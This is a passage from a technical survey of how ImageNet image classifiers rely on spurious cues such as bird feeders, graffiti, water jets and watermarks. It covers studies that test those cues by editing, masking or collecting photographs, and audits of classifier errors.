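In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) chose a class and had a computer search for a small change to a picture that would make the classifier predict it, instead of choosing a cue and checking the prediction.

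Their method uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. It adds noise to the original picture, up to the halfway point of the model's 200 steps, and then removes the noise again. At each step on the way back it adjusts the picture in the direction

$$g = 0.1\,u - 0.15\,v$$

where $u$ is the direction that most increases the classifier's probability for the chosen class, and $v$ is the direction that takes the picture furthest from the original. Both have length one. The first term pushes towards the new class and the second keeps the picture close to where it started.

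With an ordinary classifier, this produces almost invisible changes, because tiny patterns of noise are enough to alter its output. Augustin and colleagues therefore took the direction $u$ from a second classifier, trained to resist such noise, and adjusted it where necessary to lie within 30 degrees of the first classifier's direction. The resulting images show recognisable features, but the second classifier also influences them, so those features do not come purely from the classifier being tested.

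When the chosen class was "bee", the search added features of flowers rather than the bee itself, and the classifier's confidence in "bee" rose. This happened in three classifiers, to varying degrees. A possible explanation is that many of the training photographs for "bee" show a flower much larger than the bee. When the chosen class was "tiger cat", the search added a tiger's face. "Tiger cat" is meant to be a domestic cat, and "tiger" has a class of its own, but some training photographs of actual tigers are wrongly labelled "tiger cat", and the classifier learned from those labels.

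The method also reproduced some earlier findings. Pictures changed towards "tench", a fish, gained human faces and hands, because many training photographs show an angler holding the fish. Pictures changed towards "white shark" gained the bars of a diving cage. These cases closely resemble the firefighter case because the cue is something people bring with them when they photograph or handle the object.

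Augustin and colleagues show these results as examples, without rates, so they can't be compared with the 93.4%. In a study that used a single noise-resistant classifier, 20 machine learning researchers found meaningful features of the chosen class in 62.0% of the changed pictures but considered only 34.7% realistic. The method also tends to fail when the original picture is very unlike the chosen class, so changing a picture of a peafowl to fit "fire truck" would be difficult and might not produce firefighters.

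### Editing ImageNet photographs by caption

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edited real photographs more directly. It used the 50 validation photographs from each of 15 classes in Hard ImageNet, a benchmark of classes for which classifiers rely heavily on context. One model wrote a caption for each photograph, and a language model changed one element of it: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the type of picture, such as a painting instead of a photo. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then altered the photograph to match the new caption. Automatic filters removed caption edits that affected the class and image edits that didn't fit the change in wording.

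They also ran the photographs through the same generator without changing the captions, to control for any damage the generator does by itself. The table shows that it did very little.

| Model | Original photographs | Regenerated, same caption | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

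The edits reduced accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from edits that removed the class object. When Prabhu and colleagues showed 50 edited pictures to 15 people, the original label was still plausible in 95% of cases. If the class object was missing from the other 5%, those cases could account for much of the drop. For example, one edit to a "space bar" photograph replaced a typewriter with a stapler, which has no space bar. The averages are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, though the regenerated pictures show that the generator did not cause the whole drop.

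In one *LANCE* example, ResNet-50, a widely used network, recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but failed once the edit had turned the dogs into schnauzers. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that few schnauzers pulled sleds in the training photographs. The network's confidence in "seat belt" also depended on the type of vehicle, although the vehicle was barely visible. Both examples keep the class object in the picture and change what usually appears with it, which tests whether the classifier depends on that cue. The firefighter experiment doesn't do this, but *LANCE* doesn't test whether huskies without a sled are enough to produce "dog sled".

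The study also shows that it is hard to change only one thing in an image. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered the people's apparent race. Raters gave the edits 4.5 out of 5 for making only relevant changes, but 3.7 for making the intended change successfully. An edit meant to add firefighters could also add smoke or a red vehicle, and the comparison would then no longer isolate the effect of the firefighters.

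### Better editors, and ways of checking them

Editing software has improved since then. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) presents a model designed to edit existing pictures as well as generate new ones. It belongs to the same family as the model that generated the peafowl. An experimenter could use it to make two versions of the same peafowl photograph, one with firefighters added and one with police officers added.

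An image-editing model doesn't always follow its instructions. *SafetyPairs* (2025), which uses pairs of edited images to test how well models recognise unsafe content, has a language model write about five yes-or-no questions for each edit. The questions cover what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited picture, and the edit passes only if every answer is right.

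*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that requires enough pixel change inside the region where the edit should be, which software marks, and very little outside it. If firefighters were added to an image of a peafowl, this would catch an editor that had also redrawn or shrunk the bird.

Both works, like *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), test models that answer questions about images in words, not ImageNet-1k classifiers. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* verified suspected spurious cues by generating 20 images for each of 194 cases, 3,880 in total, for about $310. At that price, about eight cents an image, 1,000 pictures of a peafowl with police officers would cost about $80, and someone would still need to check them.

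People should probably check the edited pictures for fire trucks, rather than a model. Păduraru and colleagues warn that a question-answering model trained on data in which firefighters and fire trucks appear together might report a truck whenever a picture contains a firefighter. A model with this bias would reject the pictures with firefighters and no truck, which are the ones the experiment needs.

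## Real photographs that show the cue without the object

Păduraru and colleagues tested few real photographs because somebody has to find and check each one by hand. Neuhaus and colleagues had already reduced that work in a study presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2023. They used a classifier to rank nine million photographs by how much a suspected cue raised the score for a class, and people then checked only the highest-ranked ones. This produced 7,500 photographs that each show a cue for one of 100 classes but not the class object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird.

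### Splitting a logit into contributions

The classifier was a ResNet-50, whose final layer receives 2,048 numbers for each image. Instead of adding up the products of these numbers and the class weights straight away, Neuhaus and colleagues kept them separate:

$$\psi_k(x)_j = w_{kj}\,\phi(x)_j$$

The entries of $\psi_k(x)$ add up to the logit, apart from the constant $b_k$. The weighting matters because a feature can vary a lot between images without affecting the class. If its weight is close to zero, its entry in $\psi_k(x)$ is close to zero too.

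They then computed this list for every training image of the class, took the average $\bar{\psi}_k$, and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the images differ most from it. They call their version neural PCA. The images vary most along the first direction, $v_1$, and each later direction has the most remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. If some of a class's photographs contain a feeder and others don't, one of the directions may capture that difference. The method could miss a cue that looks much the same in every photograph, because that cue would be part of the average.

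The contribution of direction $l$ to the logit is

$$\alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1}\cdot v_l)\,\bigl((\psi_k(x)-\bar{\psi}_k)\cdot v_l\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The second factor is how far the image lies from the average in that direction, and the first converts this distance into logit points. The whole logit is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{D}\alpha_l(x) + \mathbf{1}\cdot\bar{\psi}_k + b_k$$

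Only the sum differs between images, because the last two terms are constant for the class.

This invented example has two features, one for red plastic and one for glass. The average hummingbird photograph has $\psi = (1, 1)$ and a photograph with a feeder has $(4, 5)$, a difference of $(3, 4)$. If the two features tend to rise together, the first direction might be $(0.6, 0.8)$. The photograph lies 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 units from the average along this direction, and the direction's entries add up to 1.4, so it contributes 5 × 1.4 = 7 points. The other direction, $(0.8, -0.6)$, contributes nothing. The total is still 3 + 4 = 7, but it now all comes from a single component that somebody can examine.

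Unlike BEE, this method doesn't need a phrase for the cue, so it can find cues that no caption mentions. But a component is only a list of 2,048 numbers, so a person has to work out what it represents.

### Drawing what a component responds to

The training photographs that contribute most to one hummingbird component show feeders, which suggests that the feeder may be a cue. But they also show hummingbirds, so they can't establish whether a feeder alone would be enough for the classifier to predict "hummingbird".

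Neuhaus and colleagues therefore had a computer draw an image for each component. It starts from a plain grey image $g$ and searches, in 200 steps, for the change $\delta$ that most increases the contribution:

$$z_l = g + \underset{\|\delta\|\le 30}{\arg\max}\;\alpha_l(g+\delta)$$

Every colour value in the grey image is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for this kind of network, the limit of 30 allows a typical change of about 0.08 per colour value. They kept the limit low because larger changes tend to exaggerate whatever the search is maximising.

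With an ordinary network, this search would produce meaningless noise, as in the diffusion experiments. The search therefore used an adversarially robust network, which is trained to keep the same answer when someone makes small changes to an image to mislead it. This means the search has to produce something the network recognises.

The image generated for the hummingbird component showed a feeder and no bird, and the network gave it a probability of 1.00 for "hummingbird". This is good evidence that the feeder is a harmful cue for this network, since the image started from plain grey and couldn't have inherited traces of a bird from a photograph. But robustness reduces accuracy, and this network, which classifies only 57.4% of ImageNet images correctly, could have learned cues that better classifiers ignore. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore added three ordinary networks (ResNeXt101, EfficientNet-B5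 and ConvNeXt-B) when they collected photographs.

### Thirteen hours of labelling

Looking at 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes would take too long, so for each class they made drawings for the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose drawings got the highest probability for the class.

A machine learning researcher then examined the ten components. For each one, the researcher saw the drawing, the five training photographs with the largest contributions, and heat maps of the regions responsible, and marked the component as spurious if the drawing mainly showed an object that didn't belong to the class, the five photographs consistently showed that same object, and the heat maps mostly highlighted something other than the class object.

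This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all of ImageNet-1k, and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked them and removed 15, leaving 322 cues in 233 classes.

The count of 233 classes is probably too low, so a class outside it may still have a harmful cue. The first labeller had about four and a half seconds per component, and the second reviewed only what the first had marked, so nobody checked for cues the first had missed. The criteria were also strict, requiring a drawing that showed mainly the cue. An earlier dataset, Salient ImageNet, used looser criteria and lists spurious features for 357 classes.

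### Feeders, graffiti, eucalyptus and water jets

For their main examples, Neuhaus and colleagues show ten photographs of each cue without the class object. All four networks assigned every photograph to the wrong class. The table compares the robust network's probabilities for these photographs with those for five random training photographs of the class, using the figures they print under the images.

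| Class | Cue | Probability of the class, five training photographs | Probability of the class, ten photographs of the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder | 93% to 100% | 78% to 94% |
| Freight car | Graffiti | 98% to 100% | 79% to 97% |
| Koala | Eucalyptus and other plants | 87% to 100% | 36% to 74% |
| Fireboat | Water jet | 2% to 95% | 53% to 84% |

A probability of 36% was enough for "koala" to win because the other 999 classes shared the rest.

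A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%, so a cue can become harmful even if most photographs of the class don't contain it. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, no other class in the training set contains hummingbird feeders, so there were no counterexamples. Firefighters likewise wouldn't have to appear in most fire engine photographs to become a harmful cue.

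The network can also recognise hummingbirds without a feeder. In two of the five random training photographs, the feeder component made a negative contribution, but the network still gave "hummingbird" probabilities of 96% and 100%. This fits a spurious class extension. The network did worse on fireboats. It gave two of the five actual fireboats probabilities of 2% and 12%, lower than for any of the ten photographs of water jets, and the water jet component was negative for both. The network may depend on the jet to recognise some fireboats, but five photographs are too few to show how common this is.

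The network's hummingbird cue may be something red and flower-like, rather than bird feeders specifically. When Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the roughly nine million photographs in OpenImages by this component, many of the results showed red flowers, and hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers. OpenImages contains few of these feeders, so they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for more.

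Two of the ten feeder photographs show bees, and one of the koala photographs shows a grasshopper among leaves. ImageNet-1k has classes for both insects, but all four networks classified the bee photographs as "hummingbird" and the grasshopper photograph as "koala". As in the peafowl experiment, these real photographs show the cue beside an object of another class. They are easier to misclassify, though, because a bee takes up much less of a picture than a peafowl.

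Water jets appear more often in the training photographs of fireboats than in those of fountains. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the networks label many fountains that have jets as "fireboat", but give no rate.

They also added cues to existing photographs by adapting the diffusion method from their earlier study to increase a chosen component as well as the probability of the class. In one example, the robust network labelled a photograph "stone wall" with a probability of 93%. After an edit that added graffiti but no part of a freight car, it labelled the photograph "freight car" with a probability of 84%. The label change is unsurprising because the search was maximising the freight car probability, but it is informative that graffiti alone was enough to cause it.

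Models that answer questions about images in words, rather than choosing one of 1,000 classes, can also link water jets with fireboats. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested such models on 380 objects, including the 100 classes from the earlier study. When asked whether it could see a fireboat, PaliGemma answered yes to a group of photographs of water cannons with no fireboat in them. Another model, LLaVA-NeXT, reported dams in photographs of natural waterfalls, the same cue that Neuhaus and colleagues had found for "dam". Jets and fireboats appear together in many photographs on the web, so other training data could teach the same association.

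### The Spurious ImageNet dataset

To compare classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They chose these cues from their 322, each from a different class. For each cue, they took the OpenImages photographs that at least two of the four networks assigned to the class and ranked them by the contribution of the cue's component. Two people then labelled each of the highest-ranked photographs "in" if it showed the class object, "out" if it showed only the cue, and "trash" if it showed neither the object nor anything close to the cue. The dataset includes only photographs that both people labelled "out".

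The supplement by Neuhaus and colleagues lists all 100 classes with their cues. "Fire engine" is not among them, and the closest is "fireboat", whose cue is a water jet. Neither the paper nor the supplement lists the 233 classes, so it is unclear whether the labellers found a cue for "fire engine". The study therefore doesn't confirm the firefighter result, though it demonstrates the same kind of error in many other classes.

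Firefighters would fit the list. Going by the short descriptions in the supplement, the cue is a person or part of a person in 34 of the 100 classes. Examples include a worker for "chain saw", ice hockey players for "puck" and divers for "snorkel". In most of these cases, the person is using, wearing or holding the object. This is to be expected when the photographs show objects in use and the dataset has almost no classes for people.

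### Scoring a classifier

The dataset's score measures how well a classifier separates photographs of the cue from photographs of the actual class object. Take one ImageNet validation photograph of the class and one Spurious ImageNet photograph of its cue, and compare the probabilities the classifier gives the class. The score is the share of all such pairs in which the validation photograph gets the higher probability:

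$$\mathrm{AUC}_k = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\bigl[p_k(a_i) > p_k(b_j)\bigr]$$

$a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the validation photographs, $b_1,\dots,b_m$ are the photographs of the cue, and a tie counts as half. AUC stands for "area under the curve", which is another way to compute the same number. Each class has 50 validation photographs and 75 photographs of the cue, which make 3,750 pairs. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

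Suppose a classifier gives three photographs of hummingbirds probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 for "hummingbird", and four photographs of feeders 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The first two hummingbird photographs score higher than all four feeder photographs, and the third scores higher than two of them. The hummingbird photograph therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83.

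Both lost pairs involve the hummingbird that the classifier barely recognised. The score therefore depends on both how well a classifier recognises the class object and how strongly it responds to the cue. A low score can come partly from ordinary inaccuracy, which matters for the robust network because it is so inaccurate. But its AUC for "flagpole" is 0.279, well below chance. In about 72% of pairs, it assigns "flagpole" a higher probability for a photograph of an American flag without a pole than for a photograph of a flagpole.

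A high AUC can be misleading too. Suppose the three hummingbirds got probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the four feeders got 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The AUC would be a perfect 1, but the classifier would label all four feeders "hummingbird". The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, not on the classifier's final answers.

Something similar happens with "quill", for which the cue is handwriting. A large ConvNeXt network has an AUC of 0.93 for the class, which looks good. The supplement gives the share of handwriting photographs that the network labels "quill" as 71% in the text and 76% in a caption. The predictions printed under the 75 photographs suggest 83%, since "quill" comes first for 62 of them. By any of these figures, the network labels most of the photographs "quill" even though they contain no quill.

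For "puck", the AUC is 0.69, and all of the photographs of hockey players without a puck are classified as pucks. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the puck "has never been learned at all", because it is tiny or invisible in the training photographs. That is plausible, but proving it would require photographs of a puck without players, and Spurious ImageNet contains no photographs of class objects without their cues.

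### Photographs chosen because classifiers got them wrong

A photograph could enter Spurious ImageNet only if at least two of the four networks had already misclassified it. This makes the dataset efficient, because every photograph is difficult for some classifier. It also means that a classifier's error rate on the dataset doesn't measure its error rate on photographs of feeders or graffiti in general.

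Suppose OpenImages contained 1,000 photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and the same two networks misclassified 80 of them. All 75 feeder photographs in Spurious ImageNet could come from those 80. Both networks would then be wrong on every feeder photograph in the dataset, although their error rate across the 1,000 was 8%. Spurious ImageNet doesn't record how many photographs of each cue the networks classified without making the error, so readers can't calculate the ordinary error rate from it.

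The rule also affects comparisons with networks that played no part in the selection. At least two of the four selecting networks misclassified each photograph, so their average error rate on the dataset must be at least 50%, whereas other networks have no such minimum. The ranking puts the robust network at a further disadvantage because it favours photographs that strongly activate a component of that network.

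One of the paper's arguments has a similar problem. Neuhaus and colleagues infer that the errors come mainly from the training set, not from a failure in training any one network, because all four networks misclassify the example photographs in the same way. But they had kept only photographs on which all four agreed. The scores of networks that weren't used in the selection are better evidence. All of them are below 1, which shows that the cues affect other networks too, though not how often they cause errors in ordinary use.

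In one small check, they collected ten photographs of the cue alone for each of "hummingbird", "gondola" and "flagpole", without using a classifier to choose them. The robust network gave the wrong class to six of the feeders, eight of the canal and building scenes and seven of the American flags. It labelled one of the remaining feeder photographs "bee" and another "fox squirrel", which would be correct if those animals were visiting the feeder.

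The errors clearly don't depend on the selection rule, since 21 of the 30 photographs produced them. The rates are much less certain, because six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the check used only the least accurate of the four networks. "Flagpole" is also one of that network's worst classes. A better estimate would need more accurate networks and more photographs, found by keyword or by human labels, for randomly chosen classes. For firefighters, that would mean a few hundred ordinary photographs of them with no truck in view, including those the classifier doesn't label "fire engine".

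## Experiments that alter ImageNet photographs

Researchers can also test a cue by changing one part of each of a set of existing ImageNet photographs and recording how the classifier's answers change. Neuhaus and colleagues chose the pictures in Spurious ImageNet by the errors they cause. These experiments don't require that selection, so their results are real error rates for the altered pictures. However, the altered pictures look less natural, which makes some of the results hard to interpret.

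### Adding noise to the object or to a cue

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used an adversarially robust ResNet-50 to locate cues in thousands of photographs without having people outline them all. Each number in the network's image vector comes from one neuron, and many of these neurons respond to something a person can recognise, such as water or a bird's head.

For each class $k$, they picked the five neurons that contribute most to the logit on average:

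$$I_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar{\phi}_{kj}$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the class's weight for neuron $j$ and $\bar{\phi}_{kj}$ is the neuron's average value over the training images that the network assigned to the class.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged each neuron. They saw the five images that activated it most, with heat maps of the responsible regions and versions of the images that exaggerated whatever the neuron responds to. They also saw the class's name and definition and three pictures of the object. The workers decided whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. The neuron counted as spurious if a majority chose a separate object or the background.

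In an early version of the question, Singla and Feizi defined a feature as spurious if removing it would not change the label. Workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious because a dog is still recognisable without them, so Singla and Feizi instead asked whether the feature was part of the object.

The study covered 232 classes and 1,160 class-neuron pairs. Workers judged 160 of the pairs spurious, and these belonged to 93 classes, or 40% of those studied. That share isn't an estimate for ImageNet-1k as a whole, because the researchers picked classes on which two networks did especially well or badly. The 357 classes with spurious features come from a later version of the study, which covers all 1,000 classes.

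Singla and Feizi extended these judgements to more images. For each neuron, they took the 65 photographs that activated it most, about 5% of the class's training photographs, and used the neuron's heat maps as masks to show where the feature is. The resulting dataset has 52,521 images.

In a second study, workers compared the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked of each neuron's 65 photographs. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons (95%), most workers agreed that the heat maps highlighted the same thing in both groups. The workers saw only these ten photographs per neuron, and their agreement doesn't show that the original judgement was right, since a neuron could respond consistently to something the first workers had misidentified.

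The researchers then added random noise to the masked region:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $z$ is the noise, $m$ is the mask, with values from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. They mostly used $\sigma = 0.25$, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 where the mask is 1 and 0.05 where it is 0.2. They decided against blacking out the region because the networks had not been trained on pictures with black patches, so the patch itself might lower accuracy. Noise leaves the content visible, which also limits the damage when a mask is inaccurate.

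For "drake", a male duck, a standard ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 95.4% on the 65 unaltered photographs. Adding noise to any of the cues, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points (27 photographs), while adding noise to any core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points (3 photographs).

This is a mild way to test a classifier on the class object without its cue, because the water is still there under the noise. The effect varies greatly between classes, as these examples from the same study show.

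| Class | Accuracy on the class's training photographs | Fall after noise on one cue |
|---|---|---|
| Wok | 71.1% | 46.2 points |
| Hippopotamus | 97.8% | 27.7 points |
| Black swan | 98.8% | 4.6 points |
| Red-breasted merganser | 97.2% | 3.1 points |
| Bullet train | 98.1% | 1.5 points |

The same neuron, which probably responds to water, produced the masks for the hippopotamus, the black swan and the merganser. A cue shared by several classes can therefore matter a lot for one and hardly at all for another. The bullet train cue came from the neuron that contributed most to that class in the robust network, yet adding noise to it made the standard network misclassify only one photograph in 65.

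*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) found that adversarial training seemed to make ResNets use the background more. Some of the cues that workers found in the robust, adversarially trained network may therefore matter less in ordinary ones.

In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some cue lowered the standard network's accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This comparison is lenient because a class needed only one such pair to qualify. It could qualify because one core feature was unimportant, even if the network relied heavily on another.

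Singla and Feizi also averaged results over classes for four standard networks and found that noise on the cues and noise on the objects lowered accuracy by similar amounts. They concluded that the networks don't distinguish between the two. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), which proposes a training method based on the larger dataset, points out that the two averages come from different images, because each includes only images with the required kind of mask. The masks can also overlap, so noise meant for the water may fall on the duck as well. Overlap is less of a concern for the drake result, because heavily overlapping masks should have produced similar falls in accuracy, and the falls were very different.

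### A cue can be necessary without being sufficient

Neuhaus and colleagues object that it remains unclear whether the cues in Salient ImageNet are harmful. If adding noise to a cue breaks a correct prediction, the prediction depended on the cue in that photograph, but the classifier wouldn't necessarily predict the class from the cue alone.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a network predicts "fire engine" whenever that class's logit is above 5, and the truck and its crew contribute separately to the logit.

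| Network | Truck and crew | Truck alone | Crew alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: truck adds 4, crew adds 3 | 7, "fire engine" | 4, another class | 3, another class |
| B: truck adds 8, crew adds 6 | 14, "fire engine" | 8, "fire engine" | 6, "fire engine" |

Network A labels fire engines correctly only when the crew is visible, but it never labels firefighters as a fire engine. Network B always gives firefighters that label, but obscuring the crew in photographs of fire engines would not change how it classifies any of them. An experiment that covers the crew with noise would detect the cue in network A and miss it in network B, although only network B has the harmful cue.

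Salient ImageNet also missed some cues that trigger their class on their own, including the bird feeder for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car". Neuhaus and colleagues attribute this partly to how it selects neurons. It uses those with the largest average contribution, and a feeder that appears in a minority of the photographs adds little to an average. Neural PCA instead uses differences between photographs.

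### Hiding the object

In the 2021 study, workers judged all five neurons spurious for three classes: space bar, miniskirt and seat belt. In the version with 1,000 classes, they did so for 15, including dog sled, ski, snorkel, puck and howler monkey. In 2022, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi built the *Hard ImageNet* benchmark from these 15 classes, and *LANCE* later used it for its edited photographs.

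None of the five neurons responded to these objects, so they couldn't supply masks, and workers traced the objects by hand in 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. Five workers traced each validation image, and a majority vote decided whether each pixel belonged to the object.

The researchers used these masks to hide the object in three different ways while leaving the surroundings visible. They tested two networks, a ResNet-50 and a small transformer called DeiT. For the results in the table, they first retrained each network's final layer to choose among only the 15 classes.

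| Picture | ResNet-50 | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Object's pixels replaced with grey | 75.9% | 84.2% |
| Rectangle around the object replaced with grey | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Rectangle covered with a neighbouring piece of the picture | 67.4% | 81.2% |

Both networks still chose the original class for about two-thirds or more of the pictures, compared with 6.7% for random guessing, so the surroundings often contain enough information to identify the class. But with only 15 options, "ski" is a sensible answer to a picture of skiers in snow whose skis are hidden, so these figures don't show that the networks would make the same mistake with more alternatives.

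The results with all 1,000 classes are more informative. The ordinary DeiT still predicted the original class for over half of the pictures, whichever method was used to hide the object. Some of these pictures test only the cue, but others still show an object of another class. With the space bar hidden, for example, the network could have correctly answered "computer keyboard".

The researchers also tested 20 classes that are more typical of ImageNet. When a grey rectangle hid the object, a Swin transformer's accuracy on these classes fell from 87.0% to 25.2%, whereas on the 15 hard classes it fell only from 80.6% to 60.0%. Hiding an object therefore usually prevents a network from naming it, and the hard classes are exceptions. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured the probability of the original class instead of the network's final answer.

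Replacing only the object's pixels leaves its outline, so it does not really test the cue alone. A grey silhouette of sunglasses, for example, is still recognisable as sunglasses. Replacing the whole rectangle around the object lowered accuracy by a further 6.6 points for ResNet-50 and 3.7 for DeiT. The outline can account for at most about that much of the accuracy, because the rectangle also hides some of the surroundings. Neuhaus and colleagues criticise both methods because the first keeps the shape and the second can hide an unrealistically large part of the picture. Even a rectangle can reveal the object, since a long, thin one at the bottom of a keyboard is likely to be hiding a space bar.

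Some unaltered photographs have a similar problem, because classifiers are usually given only a square from the middle of the picture. Moayeri and colleagues found that this standard crop sometimes removes the object completely. A classifier that answers "puck" is then marked correct even though the puck is not in its input. Objects in the hard classes tend to be small and away from the centre, which probably helps to explain why the networks learned the surroundings rather than the objects. *Corner Cases* (2025), which presents another altered version of ImageNet, also links the influence of background cues to the object's size and position, and reports that these cues have more influence when the object is smaller.

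Moayeri and colleagues also looked for unaltered photographs that show the object without its cue. They ranked the training images of each class by how strongly the cue neurons responded. A standard ResNet-50 was much less accurate on the lowest-ranked images, such as snorkels without water or people. These photographs may be difficult for other reasons too, but they have no grey patches or noise, so the drop in accuracy supports the results from the altered photographs.

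Newer models that answer questions about images in words have similar problems. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a model's input that represented the object, instead of painting over the picture, and the models still often reported seeing it. They also compared real pictures of a cue without the object with pictures that contained neither. Llama-3.2 wrongly reported a fire hydrant about seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random pictures without one. The hiding experiments on *Hard ImageNet* lack this baseline, which would show how often a classifier predicts the class when nothing in the picture suggests it.

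### A watermark on every photograph

Unlike the experiments with noise and grey patches, which remove something from the photographs, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) added a cue in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They had noticed that many training photographs for "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact there. The watermark was probably common in pictures of cartons on the web, and search engines would have brought it into ImageNet.

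None of the 50 validation photographs of cartons has the watermark. A standard ResNet-50 identified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of validation photographs overall. The low score suggested a problem with the class, but it could also have meant that cartons are difficult to recognise.

ImageNet-W is a copy of the validation set with a transparent watermark in the middle of every picture. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, so its wording differs from that of the watermarks in the training photographs. The network still responded to it, which suggests that it had learned to recognise watermarks of this kind rather than particular names.

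The results for the standard ResNet-50 were:

| Measure | Original | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all validation photographs | 76.1% | 49.4% |
| Average probability of "carton", all photographs | 0.07% | 7.63% |
| Accuracy on the 50 photographs of cartons | 48% | 88% |

Almost all of these pictures (999 of every 1,000) show the cue beside an object of another class, as in the peafowl experiment. Adding the watermark raised the probability of "carton" about a hundredfold on average. In one example, the network correctly classified the original picture as a goldfish but classified the watermarked version as a carton.

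Only part of the 26.7-point fall in accuracy can have come from the watermark making pictures look like cartons. The average probability of "carton" was 7.63%, so it can have reached 50% in at most about 15% of the pictures. In at least 11% of all pictures, therefore, a correct answer became a wrong one while the probability of "carton" stayed below 50%. The watermark may have covered important details in some of these pictures, or the network may have split the probability between several classes. The rise in the probability of "carton" is thus better evidence of the spurious cue than the fall in accuracy. This network also lost more accuracy than any other in the main comparison by Li and colleagues.

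The 50 photographs of cartons show the class object with and without its cue. Adding the watermark raised the number of correct answers from 24 to 44, so the network needed it to recognise many of the cartons. The network can also predict "carton" from the watermark when no carton is present, so it has both problems. ImageNet-W doesn't show the watermark alone, which would require adding it to a blank picture or one without any of the 1,000 class objects.

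### What changes along with the cue

ImageNet-W isolates the cue better than a separate set of photographs can. The same goldfish appears with and without the watermark, so the watermark must cause any change in the prediction, though part of its effect may come from covering the fish.

Adding a firefighter to a photograph is much harder than adding a watermark, which lies flat on the picture and can be identical every time. The firefighter has to fit into the scene at a plausible size and in the right light. Tools are also hard to add because someone usually has to be holding them. The strong response to the watermark shows that an added cue can raise an ImageNet classifier's score for an absent object, but it can't be used to estimate how strongly the classifier would respond to an added person.

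An experiment could hide the truck in photographs of fire engines instead of adding people to photographs. A rectangle large enough to cover the truck would also hide many of the firefighters, who often stand in front of it or sit inside it. Masking only the truck's pixels would keep the people in front of it, but it would also leave an outline that might be enough to identify the truck.

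## Audits of ImageNet's images and of classifiers' errors

Altered photographs show that a cue can mislead a classifier, but not how often this happens on ImageNet's own validation photographs. The most careful count comes from *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), for which five researchers examined every remaining mistake of two strong classifiers. They attributed 52 of one classifier's mistakes on 20,000 photographs to spurious correlations.

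### Reviewing every mistake by hand

That classifier, ViT-3B, was trained on a larger image collection before it was trained on ImageNet-1k. The researchers tested it on 20,000 validation photographs. An earlier study had collected several acceptable labels for a photograph where necessary, any of which counted as correct. ViT-3B's answer matched none of the accepted labels for 676 photographs.

The five reviewers discussed every new answer they disagreed on. In 298 of the 676 cases (44%), they decided the answer was correct or unclear, or that the original label was at fault. They sorted the other 378 by type, and later did the same for a more accurate classifier, Greedy Soups.

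| Type of mistake | ViT-3B (378 mistakes) | Greedy Soups (249 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Giving an object that has no class the name of a similar one | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Missing an unusual example of a class | 7.9% | 7.6% |

They also rated 40.7% of ViT-3B's mistakes and 35.7% of Greedy Soups' mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong.

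Spurious correlations account for 52 of ViT-3B's mistakes and 32 of Greedy Soups', or 0.26% and 0.16% of the photographs. Greedy Soups, the more accurate classifier, made fewer of these mistakes, but they were about the same proportion of its total. In a sample of 53 of ViT-3B's mistakes on ImageNetV2, a newer test set, spurious correlations accounted for 15.1%.

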